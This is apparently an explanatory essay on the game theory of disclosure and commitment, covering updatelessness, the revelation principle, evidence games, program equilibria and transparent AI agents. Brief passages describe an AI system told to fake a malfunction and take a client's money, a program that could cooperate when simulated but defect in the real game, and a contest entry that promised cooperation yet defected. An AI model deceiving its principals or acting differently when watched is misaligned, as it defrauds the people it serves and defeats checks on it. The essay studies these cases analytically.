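*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of problem. In some, an agent that follows its earlier policy does better in the situation it is actually in. In others, which the essay calls "mixed-upside", the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has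 landed tails, paying just loses you $100.

A comment on the essay replies that if an agent were offered the chance, a day earlier, to turn itself into one that pays, it would accept on ordinary grounds of expected utility, so an agent that can modify itself would not remain the kind that refuses. This is a good reason to prepare for such cases, but a causal decision theorist could also prepare by binding herself in advance. The reply also doesn't apply to an agent that has known it was good for as long as it has existed, because the bargain was never attractive to it.

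The objection seems right for such an agent if the situation will never recur. It is much weaker if the agent will be in the same position again with a new secret, like a firm that regularly launches products. The good and bad types are then the same firm at different times, and over 100 launches the firm can expect about 71 from staying silent and 50 from disclosing.

Even an ordinary agent can have reason to keep to the rule if it faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that after the firm shows proof once, buyers always treat it as a candid firm. By showing proof, the firm gains 0.293 now but loses an average of 0.207 at each later launch. If the chance of another launch is always above 59%, the firm does better by staying silent, even when the product is good.

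### If the listener isn't sure

Others also have to believe that the agent follows the policy. DiGiovanni considers it a big assumption that an agent could make its updatelessness credible. He discusses a bargaining commitment that is hard to verify because the other side has to know how the agent would have behaved if its beliefs had been different. Silence is hard to verify for the same reason. When a bad agent says nothing, the listener has to believe that it would also have said nothing if it had been good, and its present behaviour can't show this.

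Suppose half of all agents are bound to silence and the rest show proof whenever they are good, and the listener can't tell them apart. Of 20 agents, the ten bound ones stay silent, and so do the five bad agents among the others. Five of these 15 silent agents are good, so a silent agent gets √(1/3), or 0.577. This is less than 0.707 but more than the 0.5 that an agent known to be candid gets on average. Silence remains better than candor as long as more than a third of agents are bound.

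But an agent in this population would do better not to be bound. It would get 1 when it was good and 0.577 when it was bad, because the listener might mistake it for a bound agent. Its average would be 0.789. Being bound pays only if the listener has a good enough chance of finding out. If the listener discovers the truth about a particular agent's policy with probability r, and otherwise goes by the population, being bound is better when

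0.707r + 0.577(1 − r) > 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.577(1 − r),

that is, when r is above about 0.505.

The traveller in the desert needed a driver who could predict him only slightly better than a coin toss. Here the good type's temptation is large compared with the benefit of the policy, so the listener has to find out roughly half the time. Being predictable only a little better than chance may give an agent good reason to keep its promises, but it isn't enough to make a rule of silence worthwhile.

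### If the priors differ

So far, the agent and the listener have agreed on the odds beforehand. Suppose instead that the listener thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being good, while the agent, before learning its type, thinks the chance is 80%. Silence still yields 0.707, but the agent now expects 0.8 from candour, so it would choose candour in advance. With this listener, an agent would choose silence only if it thought its chance of being good was below about 71%.

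The listener therefore needs to know both that the agent is updateless and which prior it used. If it put its chances at 80%, its rule was to disclose, and its silence means it is bad. *Two Types of Updatelessness* acknowledges that in mixed-upside cases the claim to a higher expected value depends entirely on the agent's prior.

Hirshleifer thought differences of opinion probably matter more than the wish for insurance, and that they encourage disclosure. People who disagree each expect new information to prove them right. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. But if several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will share the cost and hold the race. Similarly, if every agent is confident that it is better than others think, they might all agree to disclose everything, even though they can't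 all be right.

It can also be unclear what the agent's prior was. Suppose the secret is the answer to a calculation, such as whether someone could break a code that the agent sells. The agent might put the chance that the code is secure at 50% before doing any work, and at 80% after a few quick checks. With the square-root payoff and a listener at even odds, silence is the better policy if the prior is 50%, but candour is better if it is 80%. The discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* raises this difficulty for mathematical facts in general, and finds no clear line between thinking too little before choosing a policy and thinking too much.

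## Truthful reports to a listener who is bound

The agent who wanted to stay silent had to bind itself before it learned its secret. The listener can bind itself instead, by fixing in advance how it will respond to each possible report. The revelation principle, the best-known result in favour of telling the truth, is about listeners who do this.

The principle covers any game in which people have private information, such as an auction or a negotiation. For every equilibrium of such a game, there is a second game in which people report that information to a mediator, who applies a fixed rule to the reports. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the second game and leads to the same outcomes as the original equilibrium.

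Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove this in a paragraph. Suppose that in the original equilibrium a player of type t takes the action s(t). The mediator asks all the players for their types in confidence, then takes the action each would have taken. A player of type t who claims to be type t′ therefore gets what s(t′) would have brought in the original game. Because the original game was in equilibrium, s(t) was already that player's best action, so the false claim gains nothing.

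### Three bids

Suppose three people value a painting at 90, 60 and 30. Each knows their own value but not the others', which could be anything from 0 to 120 with equal probability. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, nobody bids their full value, because they would gain nothing by winning. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of their value, so the bids are 60, 40 and 20, and the winner pays 60. In the truthful version, the auctioneer asks for everyone's value and enters two thirds of each figure as that person's bid. Nobody now gains by misreporting, and the winner still pays 60.

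In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The three people bid 90, 60 and 30, and the winner again pays 60. Here honesty is best whatever the others do, because a bid determines whether someone wins but not what they pay. If the first person bid 75, they would still pay 60, and if they bid 50, they would lose a painting they could have had for 30 less than it was worth to them. If the second person bid 100, they would win and pay 90 for something they value at 60. (Dishonest equilibria can exist too. If the third person bids 120 and the others bid nothing, nobody can gain by changing their bid alone.)

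The principle is a weaker argument for candour than it sounds. Bidders in the ordinary auction conceal their values by bidding low, and in the truthful version the auctioneer bids low for them, so they are no better off for telling the truth. They also tell only the auctioneer, in confidence, and can do so safely because the auctioneer must charge 60 even after learning that the winner would have paid 90. Likewise, the traveller who hid the value of the journey from her driver could safely have told him if he had first bound himself to charge $1,000.

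### When the seller keeps the bids

Now suppose the seller is free to reuse the bids. Tomorrow each of the three bidders will want another painting and value it as much as today's, and the seller will have one for each of them. The seller looks up today's bids and asks each person to pay exactly what they bid.

A person who values a painting at 90 and bids 90 today will gain nothing tomorrow. If they bid 80 instead, they lose out today only if the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90, and the gain they miss is less than 10. When the others bid honestly, the lower bid costs them about 0.6 on average today and saves them 10 tomorrow.

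Economists call this the ratchet effect, since an agent that reveals it can pay or produce more faces higher demands from then on. It happens even when the seller isn't naive. Suppose a shop has one regular customer, who is equally likely to value an item at 90 or 60 and whose value stays the same every day. If the shop asks 80 today, a customer with the higher value could buy and gain 10, but the shop would then know the value and ask 90 tomorrow. By refusing, the customer gets tomorrow's item for 60 and gains 30, because a shop that has learned nothing does better to ask 60 and be sure of a sale. The customer would reveal the higher value only if today's price were 60 or less, but a customer with the lower value would buy at that price too, so the shop never finds out which kind of customer it has.

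According to *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026), Laffont and Tirole (1988) were the first to show that the standard revelation principle fails when the designer, who sets the rules, has limited ability to commit. The 2026 paper's remedy is a trustworthy mediator who runs the auction and chooses what to make public afterwards. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) make what the designer learns an explicit part of the design. People must still be willing to take part and tell the truth, but the designer must also want to follow the plan, given what it has learned by then.

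Hiding the bids doesn't always remove the reason to bid low. Suppose the seller sees only who won and the price of 60. If the seller assumes the bids were honest, the best price to ask all three people tomorrow is 60 again. The winner's bid no longer affects what the winner pays, but the runner-up's bid sets the price, so anyone who might come second still has a reason to bid low.

### Trades that have to fail

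Even a listener who is fully bound can't always get the truth without giving something up. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it, where each knows only their own value. They prove that no mechanism can do all of the following:

- make honest reporting an equilibrium,
- leave each side expecting no loss from taking part, once it knows its own value,
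- work without money from outside,
- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

This rules out every form of haggling as well as every truthful mechanism. By the revelation principle, any form of haggling that met the last three conditions would have a truthful version that met all four.

Suppose we copy the second-price auction by having the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's, so that neither can affect their own price. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7. Both report honestly, but each gets the whole gain from the trade, so someone else has to supply the missing 0.4. If both values are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other mechanism can work with a smaller subsidy. *Efficient Bilateral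 Trade* also explains the theorem by saying that honesty requires paying both sides for their information, and that the gains from trade aren't enough to cover it.

Without a subsidy, the best truthful mechanism for these values goes through with a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. The probability density of a positive gap d is 1 − d, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

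compared with 1/6 if the integral starts from 0. The mechanism captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

| Trade happens if the gap is | Share of pairs that trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 (needs a subsidy) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 |
| at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |

The middle row comes from an ordinary bargaining game. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, they name 0.45 and 0.55 and trade at 0.5. If the values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

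In the truthful version, they report 0.4 and 0.6 to a mediator, who refuses to let them trade even though the mediator now knows that a trade would benefit both of them. If the mediator allowed such trades, people would expect this and start to exaggerate, so the commitment has to include turning down good trades.

A listener can be bound to a rule that mainly serves the listener. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the mediator is a broker who wants to maximize profit. Both sides still report honestly, but the broker blocks three quarters of the worthwhile trades and keeps half of the gains from the rest.

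The theorem requires the two ranges of values to overlap and every value within each range to be possible. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probabilities, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Any small chance of the values in between is enough to prevent this. How bad things can get was unclear until recently. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that when the two values are independent, the best mechanism always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it can do no better. (If the two sides can prove their values, they can get past the limit, as "Disclosing only to those who disclose in return" explains.)

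### When binding the listener adds nothing

In some games with verifiable evidence, the listener does as well without a commitment as with one. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request, where the merits depend on two facts and the listener can check only one. Suppose a builder wants a contract and has scores for quality and punctuality, each evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the client should hire only builders whose scores add up to at least 1. The client lets the builder choose which score to show and commits to hiring anyone whose score meets a set minimum. The client makes the fewest mistakes with a minimum of 2/3.

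A client who had not committed to a rule would arrive at the same figure. Builders show their better score, so if a builder shows 2/3, the other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3. The builder deserves the job if the other score is at least 1/3, and there is an even chance of that. The odds favour hiring only when the score shown is above 2/3. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), Glazer and Rubinstein prove for a related class of problems that the best rules are always ones the listener would still want to follow after hearing the speaker.

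*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extends this to listeners who choose an amount, such as a salary. In its example, a dean wants to pay a professor as close as possible to what the professor is worth. Half the professors have no evidence about their worth, and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. Without a commitment from the dean, professors behave like Dye's sellers. Those with good evidence show it and get 90, and the rest stay silent and get their average worth, 50.

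The dean could not do better by announcing salaries in advance. To get professors to show their rejections, he would have to pay at least as much for a rejection as for silence. But professors with rejections are worth less, so paying them more would only move salaries further from what people are worth. The best he can do is pay 50 for both. Professors might then show their rejections, and the revelation principle would hold, but the dean would have bound himself not to use what he learned.

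Hart and colleagues prove that commitment never helps when four main conditions hold:

1. Speakers can show all their evidence or hide some of it, and anyone who can pass for a second type can also pass for every type that the second type can pass for.
2. Every speaker wants as large a reward as possible.
3. For any mixture of types, the listener has one ideal reward and does worse the further the reward is from it, in either direction.
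4. The whole truth has a slight advantage: speakers show everything if it costs them nothing, and there is a tiny chance that they show everything anyway, perhaps by attaching a document by mistake.

The fourth condition excludes some implausible equilibria. Suppose a few professors have both an acceptance and a rejection. The dean could then ignore all acceptances, believing that anyone who shows one is hiding a rejection, and professors would then have no reason to show them. If there is even a small chance that professors with only an acceptance show it anyway, the dean's belief is wrong. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) supports the same outcome with a different test, based on what groups of types could achieve together.

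The second condition matters more in practice. For example, a dean might face only two kinds of professor, equally common. Those with no evidence are worth 60 and want as much as they can get. Those with a rejection are worth 30 and want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without a commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If the dean can commit, he offers 30 for a rejection and 70 for silence. Professors with rejections are then willing to show them, since 30 and 70 are equally far from 50. The dean pays them exactly what they are worth and overpays the others by 10, instead of being wrong by 15 about everyone. But to keep his commitment, he has to pay 70 to professors he now knows are worth 60.

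Hancart (2025) gives a more general test in *The (No) Value of Commitment*. If speakers have a finite number of options, commitment adds nothing if small changes to the listener's best rule change the listener's payoff only slightly. The second dean fails this test. If he cut the salary for silence from 70 to 69, every professor with a rejection would hide it, and he would pay each of them 69 instead of 30. If the first dean changed either salary by 1, nobody's pay would change by more than 1.

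Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. They argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, because even a court that could commit to a policy would choose to draw them. This is convincing for defendants who care only about their sentence, but less so for someone who stays silent to protect a brother, because the theorem doesn't apply to defendants who care about more than getting the lowest sentence.

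### Choosing to hear less

A listener who can't promise to ignore what they learn may be able to avoid learning it. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2020) gives the example of a firm's chief operations officer who must decide whether to close a branch. Two thirds of branches are viable, and she wants to keep only the viable ones open. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and decides whether to buy new equipment. Making the right investment is worth 1 to the manager, but keeping the branch open is worth 2.

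If the officer can see who invests, she learns nothing. If only viable branches invested, she would close the rest, so the managers of unviable branches would buy equipment they don't need in order to stay open. She therefore keeps every branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

Now suppose the officer sees only the reports of a neutral middle manager, who reports "fine" for every branch that invests and for half of those that don't, and "bad" for the rest. The manager of a branch that isn't viable can invest and be sure of staying open, which is worth 2. Not investing is worth 3 if the branch stays open and 1 if it closes, which also averages 2, so the branch manager is willing to make the honest choice and not invest. Of every 12 branches, the eight viable ones and two of the four others are reported as "fine", and the remaining two as "bad". The officer keeps the first ten open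 and closes the other two, and is right in 10 cases out of 12.

She could have got the same result by promising to spare half of the branches that didn't invest, but she would have wanted to break that promise as soon as she knew which branches they were. With the noisy reports, she can't tell those branches from viable ones, so she doesn't need to make a promise. Whitmeyer proves that whenever the listener has only two possible actions and doesn't care about the message itself, the right amount of noise is as good for her as full commitment.

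In the example, this works because the wrong investment costs the manager something. If it cost nothing, every manager would invest to be sure of a "fine", however much noise the officer added. The officer also needs a middle manager who won't tell her more in private. If branch managers suspect he will, those whose branches aren't viable will go back to buying equipment they don't need.

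## Agents whose code can be read

If a program did the middle manager's job and the branch managers could read its code, they wouldn't have to trust anyone to be discreet. Readable code might also show whether a judge will keep her word to acquit, or whether a silent agent would have withheld good news too. Premise 1 of the argument for full candour, that others foresee the agent's policy, therefore holds about as well here as it can anywhere.

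### Programs that play for people

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs receive each other's code as input and then make the moves. In a podcast interview, *49* (Filan, 2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes the usual example, a prisoner's dilemma between two strangers who can each take $1 or give the other $3. Both take and get $1 each, although they would get $3 each if both gave. If only one gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Oesterheld thinks program games are a fairly literal model of parties who deploy AI systems, such as a charity that publishes the code it uses to divide donations.

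*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) solves the dilemma with von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can compare with their own. The paper's program gives if the other program's text matches its own, and otherwise takes. If both players submit it, they get $3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that takes, and so gets at most $1. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

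Tennenholtz extends this to any game with a finite number of moves. A player's threat point is the highest payoff the player can get when the others try to minimize it. He proves that the players can sustain any outcome that gives everyone at least their threat point, as long as they can produce it by independently choosing their moves or the probabilities of those moves. They all submit the same program, which specifies each player's part in the outcome and a punishment for each player. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs carry out that player's punishment.

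The theorem covers bad bargains as well as good ones. In the example, where the threat point is $1, suppose the programs make the first player always give and the second give only 40% of the time. The first player then averages $1.20 and the second $3.60, but the first can't gain by submitting a different program, which would bring at most $1. Two programs that always take are also an equilibrium. Readable code makes threats as credible as promises, much as infallible lie detectors would make the threats of Parfit's threat-fulfillers credible.

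Matching is also fragile. Oesterheld points out to Filan that an extra space breaks it, as does writing "if the programs differ, take, otherwise give" instead of "if they are the same, give, otherwise take". Two people who intend the same thing will then take from each other, unless they agreed on the text beforehand.

A program that applies a looser test to its opponent's code is easier to deceive, even though it can read all of that code. Filan once entered a contest between programs of this kind, where many cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a phrase promising cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier contest in which he thinks the winning program included such a phrase and defected anyway.

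### Cooperation without identical code

It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The difficulty is circularity, since each program's action may depend on the other's. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) illustrates this with two people planning a holiday. One will go if the other goes and otherwise stay at home. If the other has the same rule, both going and both staying at home are consistent with the rules. If the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no outcome is consistent with both rules. Similarly, if two programs each run the other to find out what it does, neither ever finishes.

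In one solution, the program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument is roughly as follows.

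1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if P is provable, it is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so it is itself provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each program finds a proof and cooperates.

No real program can check every possible proof. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) cites a result by Critch (2019) that the method still works if the program checks only proofs up to, say, a million characters long.

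An opponent that always defects can't exploit this program, because there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate (assuming that arithmetic is consistent). The program cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets $3 when it could have had $4. A stricter version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects, so it exploits unconditional cooperators.

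*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that can cooperate with a copy of itself without using proofs. With a small probability ε, it simply cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting move. If two copies meet and ε is 5%, each starts a chain of simulations that is 20 runs long on average. The last run cooperates without simulating anything, and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

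The small chance ε of cooperating unconditionally gives an opponent little reason to defect. An opponent that always defects gets $4 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε dollars, or $1.15 when ε is 5%. Defecting pays more than cooperating only if ε is above 2/3.

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that these approaches are compatible. Four programs all cooperate with one another: his own, the proof-searching program, PrudentBot, and a variant that looks only for a proof that the opponent will cooperate if the variant does. PrudentBot's standard of proof has to allow for the ε. The matching program cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that independent programmers could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though it is still unclear what "robust" should mean in general. Oesterheld tells Filan that nobody has settled how severely a program should punish an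 opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

Copying works only if a program can't detect whether it is in a simulation. If it could, it might cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design their programs so that they can't determine how deep in a chain of simulations they are.

Another problem is that with more than two players, the simulations may never end. If a program has two opponents to simulate and ε is 5%, each run starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go.

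Simulating one opponent at random isn't always enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players get 6 each if all cooperate, but player 2 can get 11 by defecting alone. The others can push player 2 below 6 only if player 3 defects and player 1 fines player 2. So when player 1 sees a defection, it has to know whether that player defected first or is punishing someone else. The programs that share random numbers can work this out from the whole history of simulated moves. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than their threat point. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

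### Known rules and unknown facts

In all of these games, every player knows what each outcome is worth to the others. The only thing a player might not know is the other player's policy, which it can learn by reading the other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that earlier work on program games had left out private information. The results from these games give an agent good reason to let others see what it will do, but they can't show that it should disclose facts, because the players have no private facts to disclose.

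An agent can lose money if others can read its code. Suppose a program is selling an item that the seller values at 60 and the buyer values at 100. If neither side knew the other's value, they might agree on a price near 80. But if the seller's code contains an instruction to accept any offer of 60 or more, the buyer's program can read it and offer exactly 60. The seller has been honest about its policy and gets about 20 less as a result.

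A better program would refuse anything below 80. The buyer would then pay 80, because the program would reject any lower offer. The seller still gains from having readable code, but only because the code no longer contains the seller's value.

### Paying to look inside

Reading or testing a program takes effort, so someone who could do it may not bother. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out what the other will do.

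In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could also have told the system to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In equilibrium, Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

Now Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system and learn which instruction it has. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the system can't tell that it is being simulated, or at least can't react. In the better equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

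These percentages keep each side indifferent. Blind trust risks $100,000, so a 7% chance of being cheated makes checking worth exactly its cost. If Bobble cheats, it has a one in six chance of getting $150,000, which is worth the same as the $25,000 it gets by cooperating. The same reasoning gives the equilibrium for other checking costs.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble cheats | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
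|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Cheaper simulation makes Bobble more honest, but Alice doesn't simulate any more often. If simulating costs more than $20,000, this equilibrium disappears and she walks away. Even when it costs $7,000, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating, so publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it.

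Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of trust games, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both sides. But in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the player who simulates. Cepheus, which lost almost nothing by publishing its strategy, revealed only the probabilities of its moves, whereas simulation here reveals the move itself. A player who shows heads or tails with equal probability can safely announce that rule, but will lose every round to someone who can run the same program with the same random numbers.

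Being able to simulate can also hurt the simulator. In another of their games, one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player chooses Left, which is better for them whatever the first player does. The first player therefore chooses Down and gets 2, while the second gets 1. But if the first player is sure to simulate the second before moving, the second knows that the first will respond to Left with Down and to Right with Up. The second player then chooses Right and gets 2, while the first gets 1, which is less than the first would have got with no access to the code.

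The ability to simulate another player can leave both worse off when their cooperation depends on that player's privacy. Suppose an insurer is willing to cover a firm's ten warehouses if it can inspect one of them without notice. If the firm could run the insurer's program and learn which warehouse it will pick, it would repair only that one. The insurer would foresee this and refuse cover, even though both wanted the deal. Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which the best outcome for both players is possible only if simulation has a moderate cost, rather than being free or prohibitively expensive.

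### Showing the rule without the facts

An agent that has private information but wants others to trust its policy needs to reveal the policy without revealing the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that once an agent shares its source code, the other side may be able to read private information from the code without revealing its own. They suggest several remedies.

The simplest approach is to put the rule and the data in separate modules and reveal only the rule. The seller could show code that accepts any offer at or above a number stored in another file, and keep that file private. But this isn't enough if the buyer can also run the complete program, because the buyer could try offers of 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts at 60. Separate modules therefore work poorly for the programs that cooperate by simulating each other, unless something limits what each side can test.

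Another remedy is for each agent to place a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what the agents' programs would do and which facts those programs would disclose, and report only that. If a copy tries to pass on something that the other agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the agents and their copies make all the decisions, so no mediator has to make any. They add that secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result from private inputs, might serve the same purpose.

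Even a perfect box can't hide what can be inferred from its result. Suppose the copies agree to trade halfway between the two values and report a price of 80. A buyer whose value is 100 can work out that the seller's is 60. If the copies instead check only whether both sides would accept a fixed price of 75, the buyer learns only that the seller's value is at most 75. The agents therefore have to choose a rule whose results reveal no more than they are willing to disclose.

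The rule can also reveal facts that it doesn't contain. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) considers a seller who posts the most profitable price. A buyer who knows what the seller believes about demand can work out the seller's costs from the price. For example, if buyers' values are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the best price is halfway between the cost and 100, so a price of 80 reveals a cost of 60. The current buyer can't use this information if the seller is bound to charge 80, but a competitor or a later buyer might.

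People sometimes leave the rule with someone they trust. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out what a poem was worth to his publisher. He gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the figure, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

Their own method needs no lawyer. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a sale to a single buyer, it has three steps:

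1. The seller sends a string of numbers that fixes the whole pricing rule. The string also proves that the rule has certain properties, for instance that the buyer can't lose by taking part or gain by misreporting a value. It reveals nothing else about the rule.
2. The buyer reports a value.
3. The seller announces the result, along with a proof that it follows from the rule fixed in the first step.

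Canetti and colleagues test whether a rule stays hidden by imagining running two different rules that give the same result for the same report. The buyer should do hardly better than chance at guessing which is which. If the seller breaks the rule or starts with one that lacks the promised properties, the buyer should almost certainly find out. The researchers' method meets both requirements, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard and that neither side has exceedingly powerful computers. Secure websites rely on similar assumptions.

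So an agent can bind itself to a policy without revealing all of it. The outcome still reveals as much as it would have otherwise. A buyer who reports 75 and is refused learns only that the price is higher, but one who buys at 80 learns the price and perhaps the seller's cost. This protects only the seller, because the buyer still has to report what the object is worth to them. The seller can't use that report to raise the price in this sale, but may remember it in later ones, as in the repeated auctions described earlier.

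The agent must also show that the published code controls what it does, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list as a separate obstacle. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an announced price follows from a rule, but they don't make the seller hand over the goods, so the buyer still needs some way to punish a seller who doesn't.

### Language models that read and write programs

Publishing the contents of a present-day AI system doesn't make it readable in the sense these games require. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes neural network policies as long lists of numbers that other agents can't understand. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or even impossible to prove what a large network will do, which is a serious problem for the programs that search for proofs. Anyone with a copy of the network can still simulate it by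 running it, but this shows only what it does in the cases they try.

Lin and colleagues therefore have a language model write the policy as ordinary source code. The model reads the opponent's program, writes one in response, and revises it using scores from trial games and tests that check whether the code runs properly. Lin and colleagues report that this works in several standard coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, a task in which agents on a grid have to coordinate their movements. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, presented at a 2025 conference, with first using language models to play games in which each side sees the other's code.

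These experiments suggest that language models can use readable policies, but they don't test the difficult cases. Players in coordination games largely want the same thing, so they have little reason to hide a trick in their code or to exploit what they read. Lin and colleagues also call the model an "approximate" interpreter, so it might be fooled by the kind of decoy that Oesterheld remembers from the early contest.

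A program can also be a prompt. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe people who each write instructions for a language model to carry out. Instructions in plain English are easy to read, but the policy also depends on how the model interprets them, which the prompt doesn't show. Code is more precise, provided that it makes the moves without the model intervening. The code must also stay the same after the other side has read it. In Lin and colleagues' method, the model keeps revising its program in response to its opponent's, so reading the current version shows what it would do now, but not what the next version will do.

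## Disclosing only to those who disclose in return

A program that can read another program before acting can also read it before disclosing anything. Its author can therefore make it share private information only with programs that meet some condition, such as disclosing in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out what agents can achieve with such conditional disclosure, and their result comes close to a formal answer to whether transparent agents should disclose everything.

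### A war that both sides could avoid

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt their main example from Slantchev and Tarar (2011). Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose country 2's army is strong with probability 0.3, and only country 2 knows whether it is. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

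A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it rejects any smaller share. A weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.7, it avoids war and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.1 from the war when country 2 is strong, for an average of

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, which leads to a fight whenever country 2 is strong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton give a general formula, under which country 1 takes this risk whenever the chance that country 2 is strong is below about 0.71.

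The war is wasteful. If country 1 gave a strong country 2 a share of 0.75, country 2 would get 0.05 more than from fighting, and country 1 would get 0.25 instead of 0.1. But a weak country 2 would also claim to be strong.

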